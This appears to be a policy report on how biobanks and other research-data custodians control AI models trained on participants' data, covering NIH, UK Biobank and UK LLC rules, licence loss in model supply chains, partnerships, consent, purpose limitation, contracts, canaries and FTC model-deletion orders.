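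The guidance leaves two gaps. It does not mention membership inference, so a model could meet all three conditions and still reveal who took part. That matters little for UK Biobank's half a million volunteers, but it would matter if a custodian copied the rule for a cohort of people with one disease. The guidance also relies on researchers, who own their models and may want to license them, to determine whether reproduction is "possible", but it does not specify a test they must run. No failed attack can show that reproduction is impossible, so in practice researchers will have to settle for showing that it is unlikely, and each may set a different threshold.

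#### NIH

NIH's rule for generative models depends on the data a model was trained on, not on what an attacker could do with the model. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) classes generative models, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives" when researchers train them on controlled-access genomic data, which NIH releases only to approved users. Researchers may build such models if NIH approves the use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved. They may not keep the models after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project.

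If the university had trained a generative model under these terms, it would have to refuse the developer's request unless the developer became an approved collaborator. The notice's wording does not cover a model that only predicts disease, although such a model might also leak information about its training data. This distinction is strange, because researchers have been running membership attacks on ordinary classifiers since 2017.

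NIH described the rule as temporary. Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH said it had "temporarily paused" the sharing and keeping of these models, and invited comments until 16 July 2025. It asked how serious the risk of leakage was, which privacy techniques could reduce it, and what else might help. NIH has since published the replies and lists them in its *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*.

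NIH's next proposals left those questions unanswered because they included no rule on generative models. In December 2025, the agency proposed a general controlled-access policy that would cover genomic data, personal health data, facial images and several other kinds of human data, along with changes to the genomic data policy (NIH, 2025).

One of them, on imputation servers, is still relevant. These servers fill in missing parts of a person's genetic data by comparing the data with a reference panel built from many other people's genomes. Users send in their data and receive a result, but never get the panel. NIH suggested letting approved researchers run such servers if they protect the panel from attack, keep it in a secure system, and have NIH or another federal agency fund or operate the server. The same arrangement could work for a trained model. The university could keep the weights,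 answer the developer's queries, and switch the service off, whereas nobody can recall a file that has been sent out. Users could still attack the model through their queries, as in the Evo 2 experiment, so this would reduce the risk but not remove it.

In its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health data, asked NIH to support secure and reproducible AI development. It also asked whether secure environments or federated analysis would satisfy the policy. In federated analysis, researchers send their analysis to each dataset instead of collecting the data in one place.

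In April 2026, NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) extended existing developer terms to all NIH controlled-access repositories. These developers are mainly federally funded people who build and maintain research systems, not AI companies. They may not sell the data or pass on anything derived from them without approval, and must destroy all of it when their work ends. A company without federal funding could join only as a named partner, with NIH's approval and a contract containing the same terms.

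As of late November 2026, NIH was still considering the December proposals, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes. The list includes no new guidance on generative models. The temporary pause has lasted more than 20 months. In October, NIH announced that it would use existing biomedical data to help build very large models of human biology. If any of that data comes from its controlled collections, NIH will have to decide what may be done with the models.

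#### UK LLC

Under UK LLC's ban on taking models out, the university would have to refuse the developer's request without testing anything.

Until at least December 2025, researchers could bring existing models into UK LLC's environment with its approval. By May 2026 they could no longer bring in any pre-trained model or weights, although UK LLC expects to relax this ban as it learns more about the risks. While the ban lasts, a frontier developer cannot take its own model to the data and adapt it there. Adding AI to an approved project also requires fresh ethics approval and, in effect, a new application.

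If a trained model can never leave the secure environment, other researchers cannot test it on new patients, hospitals cannot use it even if it predicts strokes well, and nobody outside can reproduce the findings. A complete ban on export is therefore easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent policy, while there are no reliable tests of what a model can reveal.

### Models that reveal nothing about anyone

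Suppose the university's researchers train their model with strong differential privacy, a well-designed attack finds nothing, and a regulator agrees that the model is anonymous. The developer could then build the model into a product that helps insurers decide whom to cover or employers decide whom to hire. No participant's privacy would suffer, but people who joined a study for health research would have helped make a product that many of them would have refused to support. As the dispute over insurers at UK Biobank showed, a tool built on volunteers' data can harm other people without identifying any volunteer.

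None of the tests above would detect this, because they measure only what a model reveals about the people in its training data, not how someone uses it. European data protection law has the same limit. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB considers a company that unlawfully trains a model on personal data and then anonymises the model. If the company can show that operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it. A regulator can still punish the company for the training itself. But effective anonymisation removes participants' main legal control over the model even as it protects their privacy.

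The three custodians differ in how they control what a trained model is used for. Once a model passes UK Biobank's three conditions, the researcher can license it on whatever terms seem reasonable, and the recipient doesn't have to use it for health research. UK LLC came closest to identifying the problem in its December 2025 policy, which warned that modern models can predict a vast range of medical outcomes beyond those a project was approved to study. The policy required researchers to keep a model's training and use within the approved scope, and UK LLC staff audited projects for compliance. The ban on exports makes that limit effective, since nobody can use the model anywhere else.

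NIH's pause also restricts what people may use the models for, because only approved users can hold them and only while their projects last. But NIH justified the pause by the risk of leakage and asked for comments only on that risk. If researchers show that differential privacy or some other technique solves the problem, NIH will have little reason to keep the pause, and lifting it would also remove the restriction on use.

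## How research datasets and models have reached AI developers

UK Biobank, NIH and UK LLC can set rules for trained models because researchers need their permission to use the data. Many research datasets have never had anyone controlling access. For example, a computer scientist may film people on a campus, or a linguist may record seminars, and post the files for colleagues to download.

Research data have reached companies by four main routes, and the custodian's influence differs on each.

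| Route | How the data travel | When the custodian can refuse | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone copies the files from a public site | Only before publishing them | Take down its own copy |
| Licence | A named user accepts terms and receives the files | At each application | End the licence if it learns of a breach |
| Partnership | A company pays or collaborates in return for access | During negotiations | Whatever the contract allows |
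| State programme | A government opens or pays for data, often with company partners | Only if the custodian still controls the data | Whatever the programme's rules allow |

### Open download

The best-documented examples of open download are collections of faces. Researchers at Duke University filmed people walking across their campus and released the footage as DukeMTMC, which other scientists used to test software that follows a person from one camera to the next. Microsoft researchers gathered photographs of about 100,000 people from the web for a dataset called MS-Celeb-1M. Both datasets' terms barred commercial use. Both came down in 2019, after critics publicised how the images were collected and who was using them. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university ethics board's rules.

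In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied how much researchers used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were withdrawn. They sampled a fifth of the papers citing either dataset or a derivative. In sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. Their blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reports that at least 135 papers used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, many of them at leading conferences.

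Most of this use involved derivatives, which other researchers had made by cropping, cleaning or relabelling the images and then shared. Those copies stayed online after the originals were taken down. The creators also never clearly told people to stop using the data. Microsoft's only explanation for removing MS-Celeb-1M was that "the research challenge is over", which would not have discouraged anyone who already had a copy.

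The ban on commercial use was no more effective. Peng and his co-authors found 21 code repositories offering face-recognition models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and only three carried over the non-commercial term. They also read online discussions in which developers asked whether they could sell models trained on non-commercial data. A representative of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, said its lawyers thought such weights might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", though he called the question subjective. Peng and his co-authors describe their evidence on licences as tentative, and they did not trace any model into a product.

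A later check suggested that use of MS-Celeb-1M had faded. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using it in December 2022. But the investigators looked for projects by searching Google for the dataset's name, which would miss those that did not mention it, so the true number may be higher.

Companies had been among the users all along. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) examined MegaFace, another collection of photographs. About 69 per cent of its images carried licences that barred commercial use, yet the papers citing the dataset show that companies had obtained it. Its creators had no easy way to find out what those companies did with it.

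#### How licence terms disappear

Broader audits suggest that the face datasets were typical, at least in how they became separated from their terms of use. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models, or adjust them after their main training. On the popular hosting sites, more than 70 per cent had no stated licence. Of the licence labels on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets and models, that could be compared with the original author's terms, 66 per cent fell into a different category of permitted use, often a more permissive one.

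The auditors cut the share of datasets with no known licence from over 72 per cent to 30 per cent by going back to the original papers and web pages. Most of the missing terms therefore existed, but successive groups had dropped them when repackaging the data.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub that runs the model. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one of the three items had no declared licence.

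The auditors also looked at chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a recognised licence. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use if the user keeps a notice, were kept from dataset to application in 95.1 per cent of cases. Every kind of licence that imposes real limits was kept in fewer than 7 per cent. One dataset, wukong100m, forbids commercial use and derivatives, but none of the 89 models built on it carried the restriction.

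The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of deliberate compliance, because software developers tend to choose a permissive licence out of habit and would often match the original by accident. The figures under 7 per cent are harder to discount. An earlier audit by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 20.7 per cent of models trained on non-commercial data kept the non-commercial term, as did 6.7 per cent of applications using non-commercial models. The audit points out that changing the licence label afterwards does not solve the problem, because the model has already been trained on the restricted data. A developer who wants to comply has to pick a different model.

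A dataset's terms of use can be lost without anyone removing them, as happened with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs behind much of modern computer vision. Its access agreement allows only non-commercial research and education. The 2026 audit found no licence listed for the version on Hugging Face, and traced that version to 243 models and 1,709 applications.

Even an accurate label may not help a research custodian much. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 96.5 per cent of datasets with a permissive label lacked the licence text. A label can record "non-commercial", but it is too short to include the conditions that matter most to a biobank, such as a promise not to identify anyone or a restriction to health research.

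#### What the audits can and cannot establish

The audits compare labels, so they count cases where licence terms were lost, not proven violations. Someone who drops a non-commercial label may never make money from the model. The audits are also limited to popular items whose makers disclosed their sources, and only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. Frontier developers mostly keep theirs secret. They employ lawyers, so they may handle licences more carefully than hobbyists do, but nobody outside these companies can check.

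Some companies respect the terms of the datasets they use. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) describes NV-Embed-v2, a text-search model that NVIDIA released for non-commercial use only. A company representative explained publicly that NVIDIA could not offer the model commercially because it had been trained on non-commercial datasets. Customers who wanted to pay were directed to a separate NVIDIA service. NVIDIA was able to follow the terms because someone at the company had kept track of the model's training data.

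Researchers can make it easier for companies to respect licences. *MedPMC* (2026), which presents a large collection of medical images and text from published articles, attaches the source and licence to each record so that companies can filter out those not licensed for commercial use. Users are responsible for the filtering, however, and the audits give little reason to expect that they will do it. For patients' images, the project went further and withheld the hospital skin images it had used for testing, citing privacy and ethics rules.

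Copyright may be a weak tool for controlling training. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a permissive label that no rights holder had agreed to. When authors sued Anthropic, an American court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Other courts may rule differently. But if this approach holds, a custodian that posts files openly under a non-commercial licence would have less protection than one that makes users apply. A developer that downloads the open files could argue that it needed no permission to train on them, while one that evades an application process would have obtained its copy improperly.

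### Licences that name the user

PhysioNet, a repository managed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distributes MIMIC, a set of de-identified records of patients at a Boston hospital. Researchers must apply for access by completing training, proving their identity and signing an agreement that allows only scientific research and forbids them to share access. In 2023 PhysioNet told users that the ban on sharing covers sending records to outside services such as ChatGPT. It suggested cloud versions of the same models that let users switch off human review of the data they send.

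These terms control how the data are shared, but they do not keep AI developers from using them. Google researchers trained Med-PaLM M, a medical model they described in 2023, partly on chest X-rays and radiology reports from MIMIC. They could apply for access like anyone else, and they published their research. The agreement does less to limit how a company later uses what it learns from such a project in its products.

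*MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) releases model weights fine-tuned on MIMIC only through PhysioNet, under the same licence as the records. Anyone who wants the weights needs the same training and credentials as someone who wants the data, and may not upload the weights to a public site. The research team chose these terms itself, so another group could judge the risk differently. The precedent is still sensible and easy to follow, because it relies on an existing access system.

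TalkBank, a collection of recorded speech run from Carnegie Mellon University, has a general licence that bars commercial use and requires people to share adaptations on the same terms. It also keeps recordings of people with dementia and other clinical groups behind a password. Share-alike terms reached the final application in only 4.7 per cent of the chains in the 2026 audit, so the password probably protects those speakers more than the licence does.

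#### The Michigan recordings

In February 2024 a Google DeepMind employee posted a screenshot of an advertisement she had received on LinkedIn. In it, an outside vendor offered to sell data from the University of Michigan for training language models. The data consisted of 85 hours of recorded academic speech, such as lectures, seminars and office hours, and 829 student papers.

The university replied that it had never sold student data, that the vendor had given inaccurate information, and that it had asked the vendor to stop. It also said that the speakers and writers were volunteers who had signed consent forms for two research studies, that the material contained no identifying information, and that academics had long been able to use it for free.

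The volunteers consented in the late 1990s and the 2000s, before anyone could have asked them about chatbots. Linguists collected the material to study how people speak and write at university. Nothing in the university's answer suggests that anyone asked the volunteers about a commercial sale. The offer came to light only because the advertisement reached someone who objected. Because the recordings were de-identified, American research rules would probably not have required new consent.

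The Michigan case is the closest real parallel to the hypothetical cohort, whose interviews are also recorded speech. A developer has to approach the cohort's access committee, whereas the Michigan material seems to have passed through a vendor whose dealings the university did not fully control. A custodian that uses an agent to license its data needs to approve every customer itself.

#### RETFound and a non-commercial model

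In 2023, researchers at Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London published RETFound, a model they trained on 1.6 million retinal images, most of them from Moorfields patients with diabetes. Other scientists can adapt it with a modest number of labelled scans to detect eye disease or predict conditions such as heart failure. The team released the weights under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use.

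That licence restricts what people do with the model, not who may use it, so a company's scientists may download RETFound and experiment with it but may not build it into a product they sell. This restriction would be hard to enforce. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, and a Creative Commons licence applies only where the law would otherwise require permission. If a company adapted the weights for its own screening software, the RETFound team would have to suspect it and then prove that the software was built from RETFound. Patients whose scans trained the model could not sue under the licence, because they are not parties to it.

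The licence still has some value. It deters companies that check their sources, as NVIDIA did, and gives the team something to cite in a negotiation. The team later asked people to fill in a form before downloading the weights, so it at least has their names. In *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, the DRCF, a group of British regulators, advises developers who openly release a model trained on personal data to consider that they will not control what others do with it. Developers should consider this before release, as with any other open download.

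Even if a model's weights never leave the custodian, a developer can extract what it has learned by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Longpre and colleagues cite WizardCoder, a programming model that its makers licensed for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI outputs whose terms prohibited that. A university would struggle to prevent this if OpenAI could not. The hypothetical cohort's university could keep its health model on its own servers and answer the frontier developer's queries, but it would need to limit the number of queries and forbid training on the answers by contract.

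### Partnerships

When a dataset's custodian partners with a company, the custodian knows who the company is, but the contributors may not. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch did not publish the problems, so that AI companies could not train on them. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the project.

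Epoch's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI earlier. It had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and had not said which one. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back to test models independently. In January 2025 Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

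No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement. The mathematicians were also paid, and their problems contained no information about their health. Some nevertheless said they might not have taken part had they known. As with UK Biobank's early volunteers when insurers gained access, nobody had corrected their reasonable belief about who would benefit.

The failure was in the terms Epoch accepted. It relied on a spoken promise, which is much weaker than a written contract like UK Biobank's. It also agreed to a secrecy clause, which did more damage because it stopped Epoch from telling contributors the one fact they needed. A university negotiating with a frontier developer could refuse any such clause without harming its research, and a developer's insistence on one would be a good reason to walk away.

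Academic partners can also test a company's model without handing over their records. In September 2026 Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, a set of predicted effects for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to human DNA. According to *Google's map of every possible DNA typo* (Constantin, 2026), a University of Exeter researcher tried it on the whole genomes of more than 54,000 UK Biobank participants and found 22 per cent more associations in the parts of the genome that do not code for proteins.

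In this arrangement the predictions went to the researcher, so the participants' genomes could stay under UK Biobank's rules. DeepMind still benefited commercially, because it can now cite a successful test on a respected cohort. The Atlas is free for non-commercial use, and DeepMind plans to sell commercial access through Google Cloud, though it had not announced a price when the Atlas came out. Volunteers who don't want to help improve a company's product might also object to this, but a custodian could hardly forbid its researchers to use commercial tools, and the findings are available to everyone.

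Like RETFound's developers, Google offers a free version for research and none for business. It is much better placed to get companies to comply. Unlike a university hospital, it will have a convenient paid service for companies that want the predictions, and it can afford to pursue those that use the free version instead.

### State programmes

Governments can open research data on a larger scale than any single custodian can. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which directs the US Department of Energy to build a computing platform for AI in science. The department is to use federal scientific datasets, the world's largest such collection according to the order, to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses.

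The order provides for company partners, who may bring AI models, data or computing power. It leaves most of the terms to the department, which has to write policies on:

- who owns and may license the results, including discoveries that come from experiments directed by AI;
- how to protect trade secrets;
- how to vet outside users before they see data or models;
- what security standards they must meet, along with the existing rules on privacy, classified material and exports.

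In December 2025 the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. In such memoranda, the parties usually state an intention to cooperate and leave access to particular datasets for later contracts.

Most of the department's own data concern physics, materials and energy, so there are no participants to consult. The difficulty is that the order also calls for a plan to bring in data from federally funded research, other agencies, universities and approved companies. The listed safeguards cover security and privacy, but not whether a new use fits what people agreed to when they joined a study, which a biobank's access committee exists to check.

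Once a university's federally funded study has deposited its data in a government repository, the university may no longer decide who can use the data. The study's consent form would still matter if the repository applies the limits attached to each dataset, as NIH's committees do. The lesson for the invented cohort is to settle those limits, including any on general-purpose AI, before depositing anything.

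Britain has used public money to add to the data that UK Biobank holds. In October 2026 Sovereign AI, a government-backed programme, awarded £1.57 million to the company IMU Biosciences to measure the immune systems of UK Biobank participants from 80,000 blood samples. EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* reports that the company expects more than 100 million measurements from each sample and will return the results to UK Biobank over time for approved researchers.

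UK Biobank keeps far more control here than a university would under the broadest reading of the Genesis order, because IMU needs the charity's samples and later users will have to apply to the charity. It is less clear whether IMU will get the usual nine-month head start on the new data. The argument for one would be weaker than usual, since the public is paying.

Not every British programme leaves the custodian in charge, as GPs found when researchers trained Foresight on their patients' pandemic records.

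### Ten developers' commitments to the British regulator

People described in a dataset may still have rights against a company that trained on it, even after the custodian has lost control of the data. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

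*ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (DIGIT, 2026) lists three kinds of change: clearer information about the use of personal data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessment of safeguards. The ICO is monitoring whether the companies make these changes. It chose companies for scrutiny by their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO paused its work with an eleventh company, Elon Musk's xAI, because xAI is under formal investigation over its Grok chatbot.

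These are promises, and neither account describes a penalty for breaking them. But the ICO can do more than ask, and *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (ICO, January 2026) reports that its dealings with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta led to changes, including a halt to some processing until the companies could meet their legal duties.

Of the three changes, better information would help research participants most, provided it is specific. A student who spoke in a Michigan seminar in 1999 cannot object to a developer's use of the recording unless she knows the developer has it. She could not learn this from a general statement that a company trains on "publicly available and licensed data", and a custodian could not use such a statement to check whether a withdrawn dataset was still in use. None of the reported commitments requires developers to name the research datasets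 they have used.

The right to have data deleted is the weakest protection. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the ICO accepts that nobody has solved the problem of removing a person's details from a model that has learned from them. The regulator also acknowledges that current training methods make it technically hard to comply with British data protection law, and it has raised this with the government. That could lead to better methods or a looser law.

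Health data are a particular problem because, as Jameson observes in *Mind the gap*, none of the GDPR's grounds for using sensitive data neatly fits the training of general models. European regulators have proposed some leeway for developers who collect such data while gathering text from the web, on four conditions. The activity must resemble a search engine's, the developer must not have meant to collect the data, it must have been hard to tell beforehand that they would be included, and the developer must take steps to avoid spreading them.

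A participant's interview might qualify if a developer obtained it from a forgotten public copy. Records that the developer requested from the university would not qualify, and they would also fall outside the exception proposed in the Digital Omnibus.

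## Which biobank mechanisms could bind frontier developers

Biobanks designed their controls for researchers who publish their work and come back for more data. A frontier developer may do neither, so a control that works on a university laboratory may have little hold on it. Three questions help to judge each control:

- Need: does the developer have to get the data from the custodian, or do copies exist elsewhere?
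- Detection: would anyone find out if the developer broke the terms?
- Reversal: could anyone undo the breach once the developer had trained a model?

A control can be useful without meeting all three criteria. Need matters most, because a developer that already has a copy of the dataset never goes through the access committee or signs its contract.

A dating site's transfer of user photos to an AI company shows how long it can take to detect and reverse such sharing. In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, which makes face-recognition software, asked OkCupid for its users' photos. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleges that OkCupid gave it nearly three million, against its own privacy policy and without contractual limits on their use. OkCupid could have refused, but its founders had invested in Clarifai. A newspaper article led the FTC to investigate in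 2019. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models there were or how long it had used them.

### Consent to AI training as a separate choice

The university with the invented cohort could ask participants about AI training separately from health research. Their answers would bind the university, which can check them before releasing each file, but not a developer that already has the data. The answers also would not help the university see what a developer does with a file.

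A participant who withdraws consent after training can stop later uses of her record, but its influence on the model may remain, as CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, points out. The university therefore has to ask for consent before training, and should warn participants that they cannot fully withdraw it afterward.

New datasets can include the choice from the start. In 2022 NIH began Bridge2AI, which funds four biomedical datasets designed for AI. According to *Ethical sourcing in the context of health data supply chain management*, one covers human cell lines, another de-identified intensive care records, and two recruit volunteers. One of the volunteer projects, AI-READI, studies type 2 diabetes with eye scans, heart traces, glucose monitors and home sensors. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* reports that it planned to enrol 4,000 people by November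 2026 and that its consent process emphasises how the project shares data. The other collects voice recordings to look for signs of disease. Its first public release included measurements derived from the recordings but not the original audio, an approach the invented cohort could copy.

*Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (Clayton, Rose and colleagues, 2025) divides the governance of the four Bridge2AI projects' datasets into eight steps. The first steps cover which data to collect and how to respond to public concerns, and later ones cover where to store the data, how much control participants keep, and who may download anything. Because the four projects made different choices, other custodians can take a checklist from them but not a standard set of rules.

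Bridge2AI is good evidence that a custodian can settle these matters early. It provides little evidence about whether frontier developers would obey the terms, and its cohort of 4,000 people is small. Researchers running older studies cannot start again, but they can ask their participants a new question. *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* calls for more research into why people object to AI in medical research, especially in communities that distrust it. The university would need those answers to word the question fairly.

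### Reviewing later uses of the model

Access committees mostly review the use of data, not the models trained on it. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes a legal rule that would extend similar review to those models.

Their main example is a hypothetical university hospital that trains a model to detect depression from recordings of psychiatric patients, who volunteered to improve diagnosis. Nobody can recover a patient's details from the weights. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on people who phone to apply for cover. European data protection law applies when the insurer assesses a caller, but a caller who refuses may not get insurance, so consent means little. The insurer might also build the prediction into a larger risk score without displaying a diagnosis. heise online's *AI models* mentions a similar real product,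 software that a company offers employers to recognise depressed job applicants by voice.

The proposal has two rules:

1. People may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected its training data.
2. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why it was originally collected, and must keep to that purpose, even if the data are now anonymous.

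Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the duty to trace a dataset's origin "backward accountability". Developers would also have to assess risky reuses before training, including unintended ones. If they found any, they would have to enter the model in a public register, and a regulator would decide whether they could release it openly or only through hosted access, in which users send questions to the model but never receive its weights.

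The rule is justified partly by the volunteers' trust and partly by other people's privacy. Patients' recordings make it possible to infer depression in people who never took part. Those people cannot withdraw from the study, and few will sue over a single prediction. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want to regulate possession and transfer of the model before anyone uses it on a particular person. The GDPR does not regulate either once the model is anonymous. Before the EU finalised its AI Act, they also objected that the draft let providers state their own system's purpose and did not treat the transfer of a model as a risk.

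The rule suits a depression detector because the detector is trained on one dataset collected for one purpose. A general-purpose model is trained on an enormous number of sources. A strict reading of the rule would limit the model to uses that every source allowed, so adding the cohort's interviews would stop it from drafting contracts, which no developer would accept. If "general-purpose AI" counted as a purpose, the rule would allow everything. The proposal would put very large models on the register, but it does not explain how to choose a purpose for one.

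A developer could keep what the model learns from the cohort separate by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original model unchanged. The purpose limit could then apply to the adapter alone. This would not work if the developer mixed the interviews into its main training data, so the university has a good reason to forbid that.

Enforcement is the other difficulty. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe the existing principle as "often impossible to enforce" for powerful AI models. They propose linking purposes to the AI Act's model database and, according to a University of Oxford notice, plan to develop criteria for registering and monitoring models in tiers. A register would help more than a licence label, since the audits of Hugging Face and GitHub found that restrictive terms seldom reached the final application.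 But a company can register one purpose and pursue another, so a committee reviewing later uses would still depend on what the developer told it, unless the university hosted the model.

### Training inside the custodian's environment

A secure research environment does well on detection and reversal. The university can log what the developer's staff do and withhold the model weights until it has tested them. It can also suspend the project, as NHS England did with Foresight. A permit under the European Health Data Space would require a similar arrangement.

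But the developer has its model weights to protect too. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend 2025) explains that anyone who obtains a model's weights can largely reproduce its abilities without paying to train it. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A developer is unlikely to put its best model on a university's platform, and the university could not supply the computing power for a frontier training run anyway.

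This control is therefore realistic only for smaller models. The developer could bring a model it is willing to expose, or the university could adapt an openly released one. The check on the weights should cover both what they reveal about participants and who will receive them, since a model that reveals nothing about participants could still end up with an insurer.

### Contracts, provenance records and audit

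If the data leave the university, a contract becomes the main way to control their use. OkCupid shared user data with Clarifai without one. The FTC acted against OkCupid for breaking its promise to users but did not accuse Clarifai of any wrongdoing. A contract would have given Clarifai duties of its own.

Detection is the weak point because the university cannot see which data a developer trains on. Contracts would have to require developers to keep a record of the datasets used to train each model, which an auditor could check. *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data*, which sets out standards used by the Bridge2AI projects, calls for software-readable information on where data came from and what ethical and regulatory conditions apply. If datasets carried this information, a developer's engineers could filter out restricted files automatically.

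Developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so an independent auditor would probably have to inspect their provenance records in confidence. Developers also have their own reasons to keep these records. Andrews, in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, treats the copyright case that authors brought against Anthropic as a warning to companies without strong provenance records.

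The university could also plant canaries in the copy it supplies, which would be invented interviews that each contain a distinctive phrase. A model that completed one of those phrases would almost certainly have learned it from that copy. If the university used different phrases for each recipient, it could tell whose copy it was. A model's failure to complete a phrase would prove little, because a model may not memorise a passage that appears only once in its training data. The university would have to tell honest researchers which interviews to ignore.

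### Payment and an independent trustee

UK Biobank charges fees to recover its costs and requires researchers to return their results. A university sharing data with a developer could also require free use of the resulting model for the health service. These terms are easy to monitor, because the university knows whether it has received what it was promised. But they do not limit what the developer does with the data, and payment cannot undo a training run.

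Setting a fair price is also hard. Wilf-Townsend points out that a dataset's contribution to a model depends on its quantity and quality, and uses Shakespeare to show how small a share one source can be. The complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words), while GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion.

The cohort's share would be larger but still small. An hour's interview of about 9,000 words with each of the 100,000 participants would produce 900 million words, or roughly 1.2 billion tokens, which is about one part in 11,000 of GPT-4's training data. The interviews could still be far more valuable than other text of the same length, because few sources link people's own accounts of illness to years of health records.

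A university that comes to depend on a developer's money will find it harder to refuse the next request. An independent trustee would help most with this problem, because it could sign the contract, hold the model weights, commission audits and go to court. English law lets the parties to a contract give outsiders, such as the participants, a right to enforce particular terms, but a trustee with a budget is more likely to sue than a participant. The trustee could also stay in place if the university or the developer changed owner. It could not withhold data that the developer already had. No cohort seems to have tried this arrangement with an AI company, and most existing health-data trusts only advise.

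### Deleting the model as a penalty

If a regulator orders a company to delete only its data, the company keeps the product it built from that data. In 2019 the FTC began ordering companies to delete their models too. The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data to target political advertising. Wilf-Townsend describes orders against ten companies by January 2025, including the photo app Everalbum, the doorbell-camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

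Everalbum trained face recognition on its users' photos, and the FTC accused it of misleading them about this. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using those users' biometric data, and required it to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC may demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer to check compliance, and the order lasts at least 20 years.

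Model deletion is the only mechanism aimed directly at reversal. It should also deter misuse, because a company that expects to lose its model has less reason to take the data. But Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, which requires deleting a whole model over one unlawful file, however little that file contributed. Deletion was reasonable for Everalbum, whose face-recognition tool depended on the photos. It would be grossly disproportionate for a frontier model that drew one part in 11,000 of its training data from the cohort. He suggests that courts weigh the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and to the public, and whether a narrower remedy would do.

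The FTC's model-deletion orders have applied to fairly specialised tools. The FTC did not order deletion of existing models in its 2019 cases against YouTube and Facebook, or in its 2023 case over children's Alexa recordings. In that last case, Amazon only had to stop using deleted recordings for later training. The *New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles, but by 2025 no court had ruled on the remedy. Anthropic's settlement with authors reportedly requires it to delete pirated books and copies of them, but not its models.

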